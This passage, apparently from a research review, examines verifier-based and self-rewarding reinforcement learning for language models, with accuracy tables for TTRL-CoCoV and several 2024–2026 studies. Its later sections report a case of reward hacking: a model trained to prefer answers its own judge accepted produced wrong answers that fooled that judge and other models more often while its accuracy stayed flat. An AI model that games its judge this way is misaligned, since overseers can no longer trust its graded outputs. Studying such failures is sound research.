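This division follows from Li and colleagues' comparison of the accuracy of verifier-chosen labels and majority labels. The verifier's labels were more accurate where agreement was low, by more than 5 points at best, and little or no better elsewhere.

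Reward accuracy stayed around 0.8 during training, whereas with majority voting it fell to about 0.4. Label accuracy ended near 0.7, compared with about 0.5 with majority voting. The majority voting figures are odd, because reward accuracy can't be lower than label accuracy when both cover the same solutions. The two figures must come from different steps or samples, or else the paper uses another definition.

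The error rate of Li and colleagues' frozen verifier, discussed in the second section, rose above 0.35, while the error rate of a verifier that kept training fell to a negligible level. Li and colleagues do not say whether they measured these errors against gold labels or pseudo-labels. The verifier's training rewards use pseudo-labels, so an error rate calculated from those rewards would too.

The difference matters because about 30% of the pseudo-labels were still wrong at the end. If the error rate was measured against pseudo-labels, a verifier with no errors would have learned to approve the wrong labels along with the right ones. If it was measured against gold labels, the verifier had become almost perfect, and nearly all the remaining wrong labels must come from problems on which at least 40% of solutions agreed. Both are possible, but only the second would be evidence of a lasting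 advantage.

Another figure in the paper raises the same difficulty. Li and colleagues penalize the verifier more for accepting a wrong answer (−0.8) than for rejecting a correct one (−0.3), and report that this lowered the "false positive ratio" to about 0.6. That ratio could be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, in which case it still misses most errors. It could also be the share of the verifier's mistakes that are false acceptances, which doesn't measure how many wrong answers it accepts.

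The results for the generator are clearer. Freezing the verifier lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME25 from 18.2% to 9.8%, so updating it helped. But the verifier was not the main source of the method's gains. TTRL-CoCoV also gives a bonus to solutions of unusual length, to keep the generator's output varied. The next table shows first-attempt accuracy as Li and colleagues added the two components.

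| | AIME24 | MATH500 | AIME25 | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.6% | 75.6% | 8.5% | 47.1% | 36.1% |
| Verifier only | 13.7% | 76.9% | 13.5% | 45.4% | 35.3% |
| Verifier and length bonus | 20.1% | 81.6% | 18.2% | 53.7% | 38.1% |

The paper claims that removing the verifier made results worse on every benchmark. But first-attempt accuracy fell on only three of the five, and rose slightly on AMC and GPQA. The verifier raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts on all five, although the gain on AMC was only 0.1 points. On average, the verifier added about 1 point to first-attempt accuracy, and the length bonus added about 5.

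### Models that score their own answers

Some systems base the reward on the model's own judgment instead of votes. Weizhe Yuan and colleagues popularized this approach in 2024 with *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, in which a model scores its own responses and is trained to prefer the ones it scored higher. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a follow-up, had the model judge its own judgments as well.

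Later results with this approach are mixed. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that the approach brought only limited gains for Mistral-7B, whose length-adjusted win rate fell from 26.7% to 24.0% over successive iterations. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports a better outcome for mathematics. Its model learned to judge individual steps at the start and got no more judging examples after that. According to the paper, the model still judged well in later iterations, and choosing steps by its own scores worked better in the fourth version than in the first. That improvement reflects the generator's progress as well as the judge's.

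*RLSR* (2025) measured a self-judging model's errors against known solutions. Qwen2.5-7B trained on simple integrals with both error rates around 10%, and its accuracy kept improving. Rad and colleagues' model would predict this, since the catch rate and the correct-acceptance rate add up to about 1.8. But the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted rose gradually, mainly because there were fewer correct rejections. One plausible reason is the selection effect from the first section, which makes missed errors more common relative to caught ones.

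*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a much worse case. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school math problems, judged its own answers and was trained to prefer those it had accepted. Zhou used the gold answers only to audit the model. The model had to answer without reasoning step by step, which kept its accuracy low and left many errors for the judge to catch.

| | Before training | After training |
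|---|---|---|
| Policy accuracy | 21% | 20% |
| Share of answers the judge accepts | 72% | 94% |
| Correct-acceptance rate | about 96% | about 96% |
| Catch rate | 35% | 9% |

The judge's verdicts showed a large improvement, but only its ability to catch errors had changed. Since the generator and judge were the same model, one possible cause was the incentive *Soft-SVeRL* describes for the judge to become more lenient. Zhou tested this by giving the new answers to the original judge from before the training. On a subset of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the answers themselves had become more convincing.

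They also fooled judges that took no part in the training. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 57% to 77% for the larger Qwen3-14B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B and from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B. Requiring approval from three judges of different model families still let through 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones and changed nothing else, the judge's estimates did not become inflated, which points to rewarding the judge's acceptance as the cause.

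The inflation was much smaller when the model could reason step by step. After training, the judge's estimate of the model's accuracy was only about 9 points too high, mostly because the model made few errors for the judge to accept. Its accuracy was already 84% before training. The judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, although this figure comes from a single run.

Zhou reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 1.2% by requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's. Using this judge during training also kept false acceptances from growing. However, the experiment made this unusually easy because the judge was allowed to reason and the generator was not. As a result, the judge could find the right answer to about 93% of the problems that the generator got wrong. In ordinary co-training, both can reason,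 and a judge that has to solve the problem first may well make the same mistakes as the generator.
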